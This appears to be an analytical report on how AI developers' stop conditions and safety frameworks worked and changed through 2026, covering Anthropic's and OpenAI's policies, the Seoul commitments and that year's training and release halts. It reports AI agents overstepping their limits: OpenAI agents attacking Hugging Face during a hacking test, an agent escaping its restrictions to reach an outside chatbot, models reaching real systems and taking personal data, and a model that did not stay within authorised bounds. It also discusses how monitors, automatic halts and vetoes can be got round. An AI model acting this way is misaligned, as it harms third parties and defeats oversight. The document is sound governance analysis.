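| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control | When it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
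| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does | When it no longer has that evidence about every such competitor |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | It does not promise a delay |

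Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build models that can automate research. One rival can show that it has the risk under control, and the other can't. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, so the first scenario doesn't apply, and the one careless rival rules out the second. The appendix then doesn't commit Anthropic to a delay, even if its own safeguards are inadequate. People worry most about race pressure in this situation, a close race with at least one careless company. Anthropic left the case open on purpose because it believes that halting alone could make such a race more dangerous.

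The wording of the three scenarios has not changed since February. In July, however, Anthropic made its research threshold harder to cross, as the discussion of evaluation results explained. This change, which does not appear in the appendices, also delayed when the first two promises could apply.

In April, Anthropic had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. It called this a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. That freedom is worth having, but every developer has it, and no one can tell from it when Anthropic would pause.

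In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of the models it expected to build. The first scenario covers models that Anthropic is about to develop, so half of its condition may now be satisfied. The other half requires clear evidence that nobody else is close, but rivals keep their best models private for months. Anthropic can therefore honestly say that it lacks this evidence, and if it does, the promise to delay won't apply.

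Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy appears to be the latest, and the company has since announced further restraints that it has not yet written into the policy. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes voluntary steps that the company hopes to "formalize over time". These include a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that a policy proposal on the pace of development is due in January 2027.

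The essay also contains a new, informal promise to stop. Amodei writes that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that if Anthropic came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". This promise depends only on the company's leaders changing their minds, whereas the 2023 promise depended on a gap between a model's level and its safeguards, which outsiders could at least have tried to measure.

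### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's early promise was simpler than Anthropic's. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It rated each model before and after safeguards. It promised to deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and to develop it further only if that rating was high or below. OpenAI would therefore have had to stop developing any model whose critical rating it couldn't bring down.

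OpenAI replaced this system in April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the high and critical levels and applies them to a model's capabilities instead of to the risk left after safeguards. Before release, a model with high capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with critical capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a critical standard. Persuasion is no longer a tracked area, so the rule against releasing a highly persuasive model without adequate safeguards no longer applies.

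Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new structure was more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't say how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work. Two people could agree on a test's results and still disagree about whether the company had sufficiently minimised the risk.

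The 2025 framework also has a competitor clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the change, attaches four qualifications. The company would:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has actually changed;
- acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment;
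- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

In the full framework, "more protective" means more protective than the other developer's safeguards. OpenAI therefore can't drop below the rival's level, but it can drop most of the way there. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 2, OpenAI could move to 3 and still satisfy the fourth qualification. If every other developer adopted the same clause, all of them could end up just above the least careful company.

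The third qualification is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI doesn't say how much additional risk is meaningful. Suppose the rival's system has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and OpenAI's has a 1% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 5%. If weaker safeguards raise OpenAI's figure to 3%, the total rises to about 6.9%. OpenAI could describe that as an increase of almost two percentage points or of nearly two-fifths. The company itself judges whether it has met this qualification and every other one except the public acknowledgement, which outsiders can see.

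Anthropic's 2024 footnote was looser than OpenAI's clause because it didn't require the company to remain safer than the rival. Anthropic's present policy is also looser. OpenAI keeps its requirements until it has confirmed that a competitor has behaved badly, while Anthropic promises a delay only if it can confirm that it is well ahead or that its competitors are behaving well. A company that knows little about its rivals would therefore still be bound by OpenAI's wording but not by Anthropic's.

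### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the announcement to Astra, a then-unreleased model that had neared the critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI was therefore revising its rules when the strictest of them was close to applying.

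The new version doesn't seem to have appeared by late November. OpenAI designated Astra as critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 text. The whole text, including the sentence about halting development, was presumably still in force at the time.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. A Russian news report, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), relays the Financial Times' account that in late July OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, which used to apply that framework, and divided its work among other teams. This need not weaken the tests, but it leaves no single team whose main job is to notice that a threshold has been crossed.

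OpenAI's most definite stop condition is in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a description of its precautions from training to release published on 18 November, rather than in either framework. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), on the Japanese site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also order a research run to stop, and the model's output must then end within 35 seconds. The automatic stop doesn't require anyone to interpret a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", but it covers only one kind of failure and doesn't address whether OpenAI should train a more dangerous model in the first place.

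### What sixteen companies agreed in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, along with developers from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish thresholds at which the risks from its models would be intolerable unless reduced. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

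The Seoul text contains no exception for competition, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's present position that it can't commit alone to what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic could reply that each signatory sets its own thresholds, so a company can count only the risk it adds to the danger others already create when defining intolerable risk. That reading may be technically possible, but it would let a signatory deploy almost anything once a rival had deployed something similar, and the commitment not to deploy at all would then mean very little. The commitments are voluntary, and no body is responsible for deciding which reading is right.

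Other signatories also made their promises depend on rivals. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model neared a dangerous level before safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or introduce further protocols. In the 2025 versions, it wrote that its response might involve a pause. It also said in February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It didn't specify which organisations or how many.

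Meta's 2025 framework sounds stricter, but its promise to stop may not apply once a rival has released a similar model. Under the framework, Meta would not release a model with high risk and would stop developing one with critical risk. A model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes that Meta lists. If a rival's model already gives the same help to someone building a weapon, Meta's model is not unique and may not count as critical. Meta has no competitor clause to invoke or announce, because its definition of critical risk already takes rivals' models into account.

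xAI's August 2025 framework set numerical limits on test results and a vaguer rule for emergencies. Under the emergency rule, xAI might temporarily shut down a system if continuing to run it would materially and unjustifiably increase the chance of a catastrophe. The word "unjustifiably" leaves room to argue during an emergency about whether the benefits justify the risk.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company would pause development if it couldn't achieve the safeguards it had said were necessary, and whether it had explained how it would do so. No company scored above 50% on this criterion, and eight scored 25% or less. METR had found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve policies. These results are compatible because METR counted the companies that mentioned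 a halt, while the study judged how well they had specified it.

The scores measure written policies, so a company might be more or less willing to stop than its score implies. They also depend on criteria that the reviewers borrowed from older, more regulated industries. They are still a useful baseline for Anthropic's rewrite, because the study appeared two months before it. Even the earlier policies that critics now miss were poor by the standards of those industries.

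### The argument over Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change besides its argument that halting alone could make the world less safe. In its announcement, it described a zone of ambiguity in which tests could neither rule out that a model was dangerous nor convince the public that it was. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards, because RAND had judged that the highest level of security was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

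If a company can't meet a condition, promising to stop until it does means promising to stop indefinitely. Anthropic probably didn't intend that in 2023. But it could have kept the promise and said openly that it expected a long halt, or replaced the impossible standard with a demanding one that it could meet. Making the delay depend on competitors needs the separate argument about one company halting while others continue.

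Karnofsky complains that the old rules misdirected effort. He also argues that companies should set goals they can achieve if they try hard, because staff will organise themselves around those, whereas an unattainable requirement encourages them to look for a convenient interpretation. The first roadmap goals give him some support. Anthropic had promised to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as paying outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* states that the company completed the work on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But the company already had a technical approach in mind and "moderate confidence" of success when it set the goal, and the promise did not require it to give up a valuable model.

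Defenders of the rewrite point out that the policy was never permanent. Its earlier versions allowed the board to change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, and Anthropic had called it a living document.

Critics answer that Anthropic's staff had encouraged people to rely on the policy. In October 2023, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, published a widely read essay titled "RSPs are pauses done right". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, several people on LessWrong reported that employees had described it to them as binding, sometimes while recruiting them or arguing that a legal pause was unnecessary. Most of these reports are recollections of private conversations, so it's hard to know how common such conversations were or exactly what anyone said. But Hubinger's essay is public, and its case for such policies depended on companies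 following through when a trigger was met.

Both sides can be right about the text. A company may reserve the right to amend a promise and still mislead people about how readily it will do so. If employees had said "we will pause unless our board decides otherwise", they would have reassured fewer listeners.

The criticism continued in October 2026, when, as Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the loss of unilateral commitments to slow or stop among the reasons he no longer knew what Anthropic stood for. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model and supporting a Californian safety law. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money or time for safety, but they don't replace the lost commitments, because outsiders learned of each decision only after the company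 had made it.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have required at least fourth-level security, designed to resist theft by states, if AI research accelerated dramatically. Anthropic had not finished defining that level. Eight and a half months after dropping the requirement, it announced that it had met a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The two definitions of dramatic acceleration differ, so we can't be certain that the old threshold would have been met. If it had been, and the security wasn't ready, Anthropic would have had to stop training its strongest models or change the policy while preparing for its stock-market launch.

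But Anthropic might never have made the announcement under the old policy. As GovAI pointed out, the company had a strong incentive not to declare a higher threshold reached, because it would then have had to halt. Making the consequences milder made it easier for Anthropic to be candid. In November it declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, when it could have waited for firmer evidence. This is probably the best argument for the rewrite. It also implies that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because the company that had to halt also decided whether the trigger had occurred.

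An independent judge would have addressed that problem without removing the halt. Anthropic accepts this in principle. Until third parties take on that role, it has chosen to report honestly and face mild consequences, rather than set severe consequences that it might avoid by reporting less honestly. People who trust the company will think this a sensible trade, but skeptics will notice that it gave up the halt immediately, while judging by third parties is still only a recommendation.

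### Which broken promises would outsiders notice?

An outsider must know both that the condition for stopping was met and that the work continued to catch a developer breaking a promise to stop. For most of the promises made since 2023, at least one of these facts is private.

| Promise | What an outsider would have to know | Can they find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards lag behind (Anthropic, 2023) | How dangerous the newest model is, and how good its safeguards are | Mostly from Anthropic itself |
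| Release only at medium risk or below (OpenAI, 2023) | The risk left after safeguards | OpenAI published its own rating |
| Acknowledge any change made because of a rival (OpenAI, 2025) | Whether OpenAI has lowered its requirements | Only if it acknowledges the change or someone leaks it |
| Delay while significantly ahead (Anthropic, 2026) | The abilities of every leading company's unreleased models | No |
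| Publish a risk report every three to six months (Anthropic, 2026) | The date | Yes |
| Stop training if a model reaches the internet (OpenAI, 2026) | What OpenAI's monitoring recorded | No, unless the model does something visible |

Outsiders have caught companies missing public deadlines, which takes no expertise. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. Campaigners announced in May that the company had missed the date, and xAI published the final version in August. In 2024, Anthropic admitted in its review of its policy's first year that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late. That deadline was internal, so outsiders could not have known Anthropic had missed it if the company had not said so.

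Accusations about substance are much harder to settle. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company was treating as highly capable at hacking. The group said the framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The group had found a mismatch between two public documents, which is usually as much as an outsider can do, and OpenAI then interpreted the disputed wording itself.

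Outsiders can catch changes to a policy's text much more easily than violations of it. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and publishes marked-up comparisons for many of them, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes to the policy since the previous report. Everyone could see in February that the company had dropped its pledge. A real advantage of written promises is that a company has to retract them in public, even if outsiders never get the chance to see it break them.

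Employees can check much more than outsiders can. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. In July it reduced this to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some material. The rest now see lightly redacted versions. Staff can report violations anonymously, and their agreements with the company must not stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review, which checks whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were right.

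Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access much like an employee's. They could check promises that nobody else can, such as a promise to have a model's safeguards ready before training continues. How useful they are for this depends on whether they may tell the public, without the company's permission, that a trigger has been met.

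## What halted AI training and releases in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work on advanced models in 2026, and the US government acted against a model that was already on sale. The maker of the coding agent knew in advance that a sixth serious incident would halt the agent. The real halts followed accidents, worrying test results or a change of mind, and people mostly decided the terms at the time. To compare these halts with a proper stop condition, we need to know whether anyone had written down the trigger, who decided, what stopped, what had to happen before work resumed, and what rivals did meanwhile.

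### Mythos and Fable 5

The longest delay of the year was Anthropic's, and it did not follow an accident. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic's calls for a slowdown, quotes the post. Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for the public in April, but an unauthorised group got access to it on the day of the announcement. Anthropic made the decision to delay itself, and no published test result seems to have determined when the delay would end.

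The US government was responsible for the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June. Soon after the launch, officials flagged Anthropic's new models as dangerous because a jailbreak, a way around their safeguards, could apparently get a model to point out weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without a jailbreak, according to Fortune (2026). Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. Companies also used these models to find flaws in their own software, so the suspension took a tool away from defenders as well as attackers.

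If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, suspending Fable 5 alone moved customers to its competitors without removing the danger. A rule written beforehand could have defined the dangerous ability and applied to every model that had it. The officials may have had evidence that they couldn't publish, but nobody seems to have agreed in advance what would justify a suspension, given the argument over whether the flaw mattered. Even Anthropic's partners had mixed interests. Amazon has invested in the company but also sells rival models, and an analyst told Fortune that Amazon wouldn't suffer much if the leader had a setback. Anthropic continued the product line after the suspension, releasing Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

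### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Even a rule that halted all testing after a break-in would have taken effect a week late, because OpenAI didn't yet know its agents had broken in.

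OpenAI had a written trigger that might have applied. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model Critical in hacking if it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) within days of the announcement that the company might already have crossed this threshold. But under the framework, people who work for OpenAI decide whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was entirely new.

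On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL is the training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned RL run remained on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the breach, and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a newsletter that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

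During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its training environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Before starting the largest run, it wanted smaller runs to provide "more evidence of alignment". This was a condition for restarting, but OpenAI did not publish how much evidence would be enough. It started the run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. Outsiders can't tell whether it did so because the evidence had become convincing or because it was unwilling to wait longer.

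It is also unclear who inside OpenAI made the final decision to pause in August. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, leads the company's Safety and Security Committee, and Fortune (2025) reports that regulators in California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure. But OpenAI presented the pause as a company-wide decision. It had split up its Preparedness team only weeks earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* offers a favourable reading of that change, that risk experts have more influence when they sit with the engineers, and cites the August slowdown as support. The pause shows that OpenAI could still stop without a central team, but not whether it stopped early enough.

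The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. Its monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If the company has a fixed number of chips and the figure applies to all its development work, that leaves about 17% less computing power for everything else (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). This is like losing two months of research every year, whereas the pause stopped one kind of training for two weeks. A rival that skips the monitoring keeps this advantage long after the pause ends, so the pressure to cut back on monitoring may last longer than the pressure to end a pause.

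### What Anthropic did that summer

Anthropic did not publicly join the pause. It argued that its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios noted that both companies were slowing some releases or offering new models to selected partners first, but that "neither is stopping".

The guardrails had already failed in testing. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations. In a post on 31 August, it disclosed that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. If that pause was already under way in mid-August, Anthropic was doing, on a smaller scale, what it said it didn't need to do. Its halt was narrower than OpenAI's and attracted less attention, but both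 companies stopped the activity that had gone wrong and kept selling their products.

More details came out in October, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that a testing partner's mistake let four models reach real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. In one session, a model trying to complete an impossible task gained control of another party's system and obtained someone's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight. But for a stop condition, intent matters less than how long the sessions lasted, because a rule that halts a test as soon as a model contacts an outside system can be applied without determining intent.

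### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The version for general users refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking ability.

The model met the most serious trigger in OpenAI's policy and went on sale the same week. The release may still have complied with the policy, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The company had spent August strengthening its safeguards and had kept its largest training run on hold for part of that month. A restricted release of a model may be safer than an unrestricted release of a slightly weaker one, because most customers never need help with an advanced attack.

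The restrictions on customers address only part of the danger, though. The agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, where a filter on customers' requests offers no protection. The relevant safeguards for that risk are those around training and evaluation, where OpenAI had another failure less than three weeks after the release.

The difference in how Fable 5 and Astra were treated is hard to justify. The government acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 over an ability that Anthropic called minor, while OpenAI released Astra two days after placing it in the company's most dangerous category. Officials may have judged Astra's safeguards stronger, but a developer watching both cases would learn little about which results lead to a halt.

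### The stopped run and the shelved model

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert but did not stop the run automatically, and the company shut it down after a person reviewed the alert. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This pause was much broader than the one in August, which had not covered evaluation. The Associated Press connected the pause to different events, in which agents had probed US government websites over the summer, so the reports differ on what triggered it.

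OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This restart condition is weaker than the one for the coding agent, because OpenAI can regain confidence when the fault is gone or simply when the delay has begun to hurt its business.

About a week later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. Of all the decisions that year, this one most resembles a working release gate, because the tests found the problem before release. But OpenAI had not published a limit on unauthorised behaviour, so nobody outside the company knows how badly the model did or what score would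 have been good enough.

The decision may also have required OpenAI to give up only one version. A month later, the blogger Zvi was already waiting to see GPT-6.2 Astra. Dropping a flawed version is easier when its successor is close, just as AstraZeneca could pause a trial more easily because it expected an answer soon.

### Rules that halt without a meeting

OpenAI's new rules respond to these failures. Before a training run can start, its team has to make a safety case. Several executives can veto a run. If nobody answers an alert, the run is to suspend automatically. A central halt system also blocks models from operating if the halt system itself fails.

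Requiring a safety case for training puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to continue. Thiokol's engineers lost the argument about Challenger because they had to prove the launch was unsafe. Under OpenAI's rule, a researcher with inconclusive evidence should win the argument, because the team hasn't made its case. The outcome then depends on who judges the case, because someone who wants the run to go ahead can be satisfied by a written argument.

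Vetoes make it more likely that someone will stop a dangerous run. Suppose three executives can each block a run, and each would recognise a dangerous one half the time. If they judge independently, at least one will object to a dangerous run 87.5% of the time, because the chance that all three miss it is 0.5³. Vetoes also stop more safe runs. If each executive wrongly objects to 5% of safe runs, together they will block about 14%. But the executives share the same information and the same interest in OpenAI's success, so they will tend to miss the same dangers and block fewer than 87.5% of dangerous runs.

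The rule about unanswered alerts removes a weakness that O'Brien and colleagues worried about, in which a fault appears while the managers are asleep. If a halt needed somebody's decision, the run would continue until somebody responded. Under the new rule the run stops if nobody answers, much as a train stops when its driver lets go of a safety handle. OpenAI still has to define what counts as an answer. If staff can keep a run going by clicking a button, a tired engineer who gets forty false alarms a night will click it. It would be safer to require a short written reason and have somebody outside the team read a sample of them.

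The central halt follows the same principle. A train's air brakes engage when they lose pressure, so a burst pipe stops the train. Likewise, a broken connection to OpenAI's halt system should leave the models blocked. But this means an ordinary software fault can stop everything, including safe work. The more often this happens, the more engineers will want a way around the system, and a permanent bypass would bring back the original problem. OpenAI therefore needs to make the halt system very reliable as well as safe when it fails.

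The safety case and the vetoes depend on people's judgement, but the automatic suspension and the central halt don't require anyone to make a decision during an emergency. These two are the closest thing in the 2026 halts to the rule for the coding agent. They also cover a narrower danger, because an automatic system can detect an unanswered alert but can't determine that the next model will be too capable to train safely.

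### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and needed at least six weeks to reach it. No incident or suspected incident had caused the delay.

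Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Tech Trenches, the pause applies to some newer models and will last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. Scripps News reports that Anthropic used the extra time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to set up computing systems that protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

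Both halts were partial. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and customers could keep using them. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. That is better than a fixed end date, which would let training start whether or not the work was finished. But Anthropic hasn't published the standard it is trying to reach, so it is unclear what would satisfy the company.

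Anthropic's written policy doesn't seem to have triggered the delay either. The company declared on 10 November that its threshold for automated research had been met, but it had disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October. Anthropic slowed down before it formally recognised the danger, which counts in its favour, so the delay isn't evidence that the threshold works.

### A delay with no published starting date

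Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. The company had never published the original November date, nobody outside will see training begin in January, and Anthropic decides for itself when the security work is complete. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised the possibility that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Its computers would then be in use as much as ever, and the "delay" would be an ordinary part of the schedule.

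The prospectus is the best evidence against the most cynical view, that Anthropic invented the delay after its listing to look responsible. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to improve its protection against theft. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November, still before the shares went on sale. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in such a document, and even Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic probably did move something.

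Anthropic gave slightly different reasons for the delay at different times. In the prospectus, it emphasised protection against theft and listed the delay among the risks to its business. Five weeks later, Amodei added alignment and presented the delay as a matter of principle. Both accounts could be true, since a company can have several reasons and give investors the one that affects them most. But Anthropic faces legal risk if it misleads investors, so the evidence is stronger for the security work than for the alignment work.

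A prospectus also can't show whether the delay was long enough. Anthropic could start training in January with its security half finished and not have lied to anyone. Other commenters argued that a fake pause would be a foolish risk, because an employee would probably expose it and Anthropic would lose a lot of trust for little gain. That argument is reasonable for an outright lie, but weaker if the company exaggerates how much a normal break in its schedule cost, since staff could honestly disagree about that.

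A developer could easily reduce this problem by giving its planned training dates to an outside evaluator before deciding on any delay. The evaluator would later confirm publicly when the run started, without having to reveal anything about the model. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators who could do this, but Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. A record of dates would reveal much less than most of what evaluators already see.

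### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

The two-week wait is meant to interrupt a loop in which each model helps to build its successor before anyone has examined it properly. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that models could pass their flaws on to later ones in ways that are hard to detect, and acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. METR had about two weeks for its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5, so the wait is long enough for a serious first look at a model,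 but not for an investigation like METR's eleven weeks at the company.

The two-week wait probably has a modest effect on speed. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 48 days apart. Adding the full wait to a cycle of that length would extend it to 62 days and reduce the pace by about 23%. The real reduction should be much smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait and they spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

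Tech Trenches' main objection is that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. For example, a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning makes the model both safer and more capable, so a team could honestly classify the project as either safety or capabilities research. Anthropic has suggested that an evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic hasn't said whether anyone will check the 14-day wait or publish a record of which projects used the new model, and such a record would matter more than the exact length of the wait.

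Anthropic's rule also sets a fixed waiting period but apparently no test result that would extend it. If evaluators found on the thirteenth day that a model had hidden its mistakes during testing, somebody would still have to decide to extend the wait while research teams expected the model the next morning. Adding a condition, such as no unresolved serious findings, would make the waiting period a stop condition.

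### How much the race mattered

| Halt | Trigger published beforehand | Who decided | What stopped | Condition for resuming | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, February to June | None known | Anthropic | General release | None known | OpenAI had GPT-5.5 on sale by June |
| Fable 5, June | None known | US government | Access to the model | None known | Sold models that Anthropic called comparable |
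| OpenAI, August | Critical level, not yet declared | OpenAI | Two weeks of RL training, and its largest run | More evidence of alignment, amount not given | Anthropic said it needed no such pause |
| OpenAI, September | None known | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its best models | Confidence in new safeguards | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No published limit | OpenAI | Public release | None known | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
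| Anthropic, November | None known | Anthropic | Pretraining and some general releases | Anthropic's own satisfaction | OpenAI had already slowed in the autumn |

Anthropic and OpenAI both made halts without waiting for a regulator. Anthropic gave up months of its lead with Mythos. OpenAI abandoned a model it was about to sell, and it paused training twice in two months. These cases contradict a simple theory of race pressure in which no company ever stops while a rival continues. Under the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, firms would have done none of this if they believed each halt would hurt them as much as in the example.

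The costs may have been much lower than in the example. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If its next model would raise sales by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion. The company had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It would also keep paying for computers during a delay, because it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers regardless of how its business does, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But it can use those machines for other work while a training run waits.

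By contrast, after a six-month halt, Anthropic could be selling something that customers could get elsewhere for almost nothing. More than 80% of that quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, and freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Apart from Mythos, none of the halts with a known length came close to six months. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right that it could use up half of a three-month lead, but a company could still compete after a halt of that length.

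There is little sign that customers or investors punished the companies that halted. OpenAI, which paused its training in August, did better that summer than Anthropic, which said it didn't need to pause. Anthropic's growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and Zvi writes that it struggled compared with OpenAI, whose Astra model impressed people. Too much else was happening for this to show that pausing helps, but the pause can't have been a commercial disaster.

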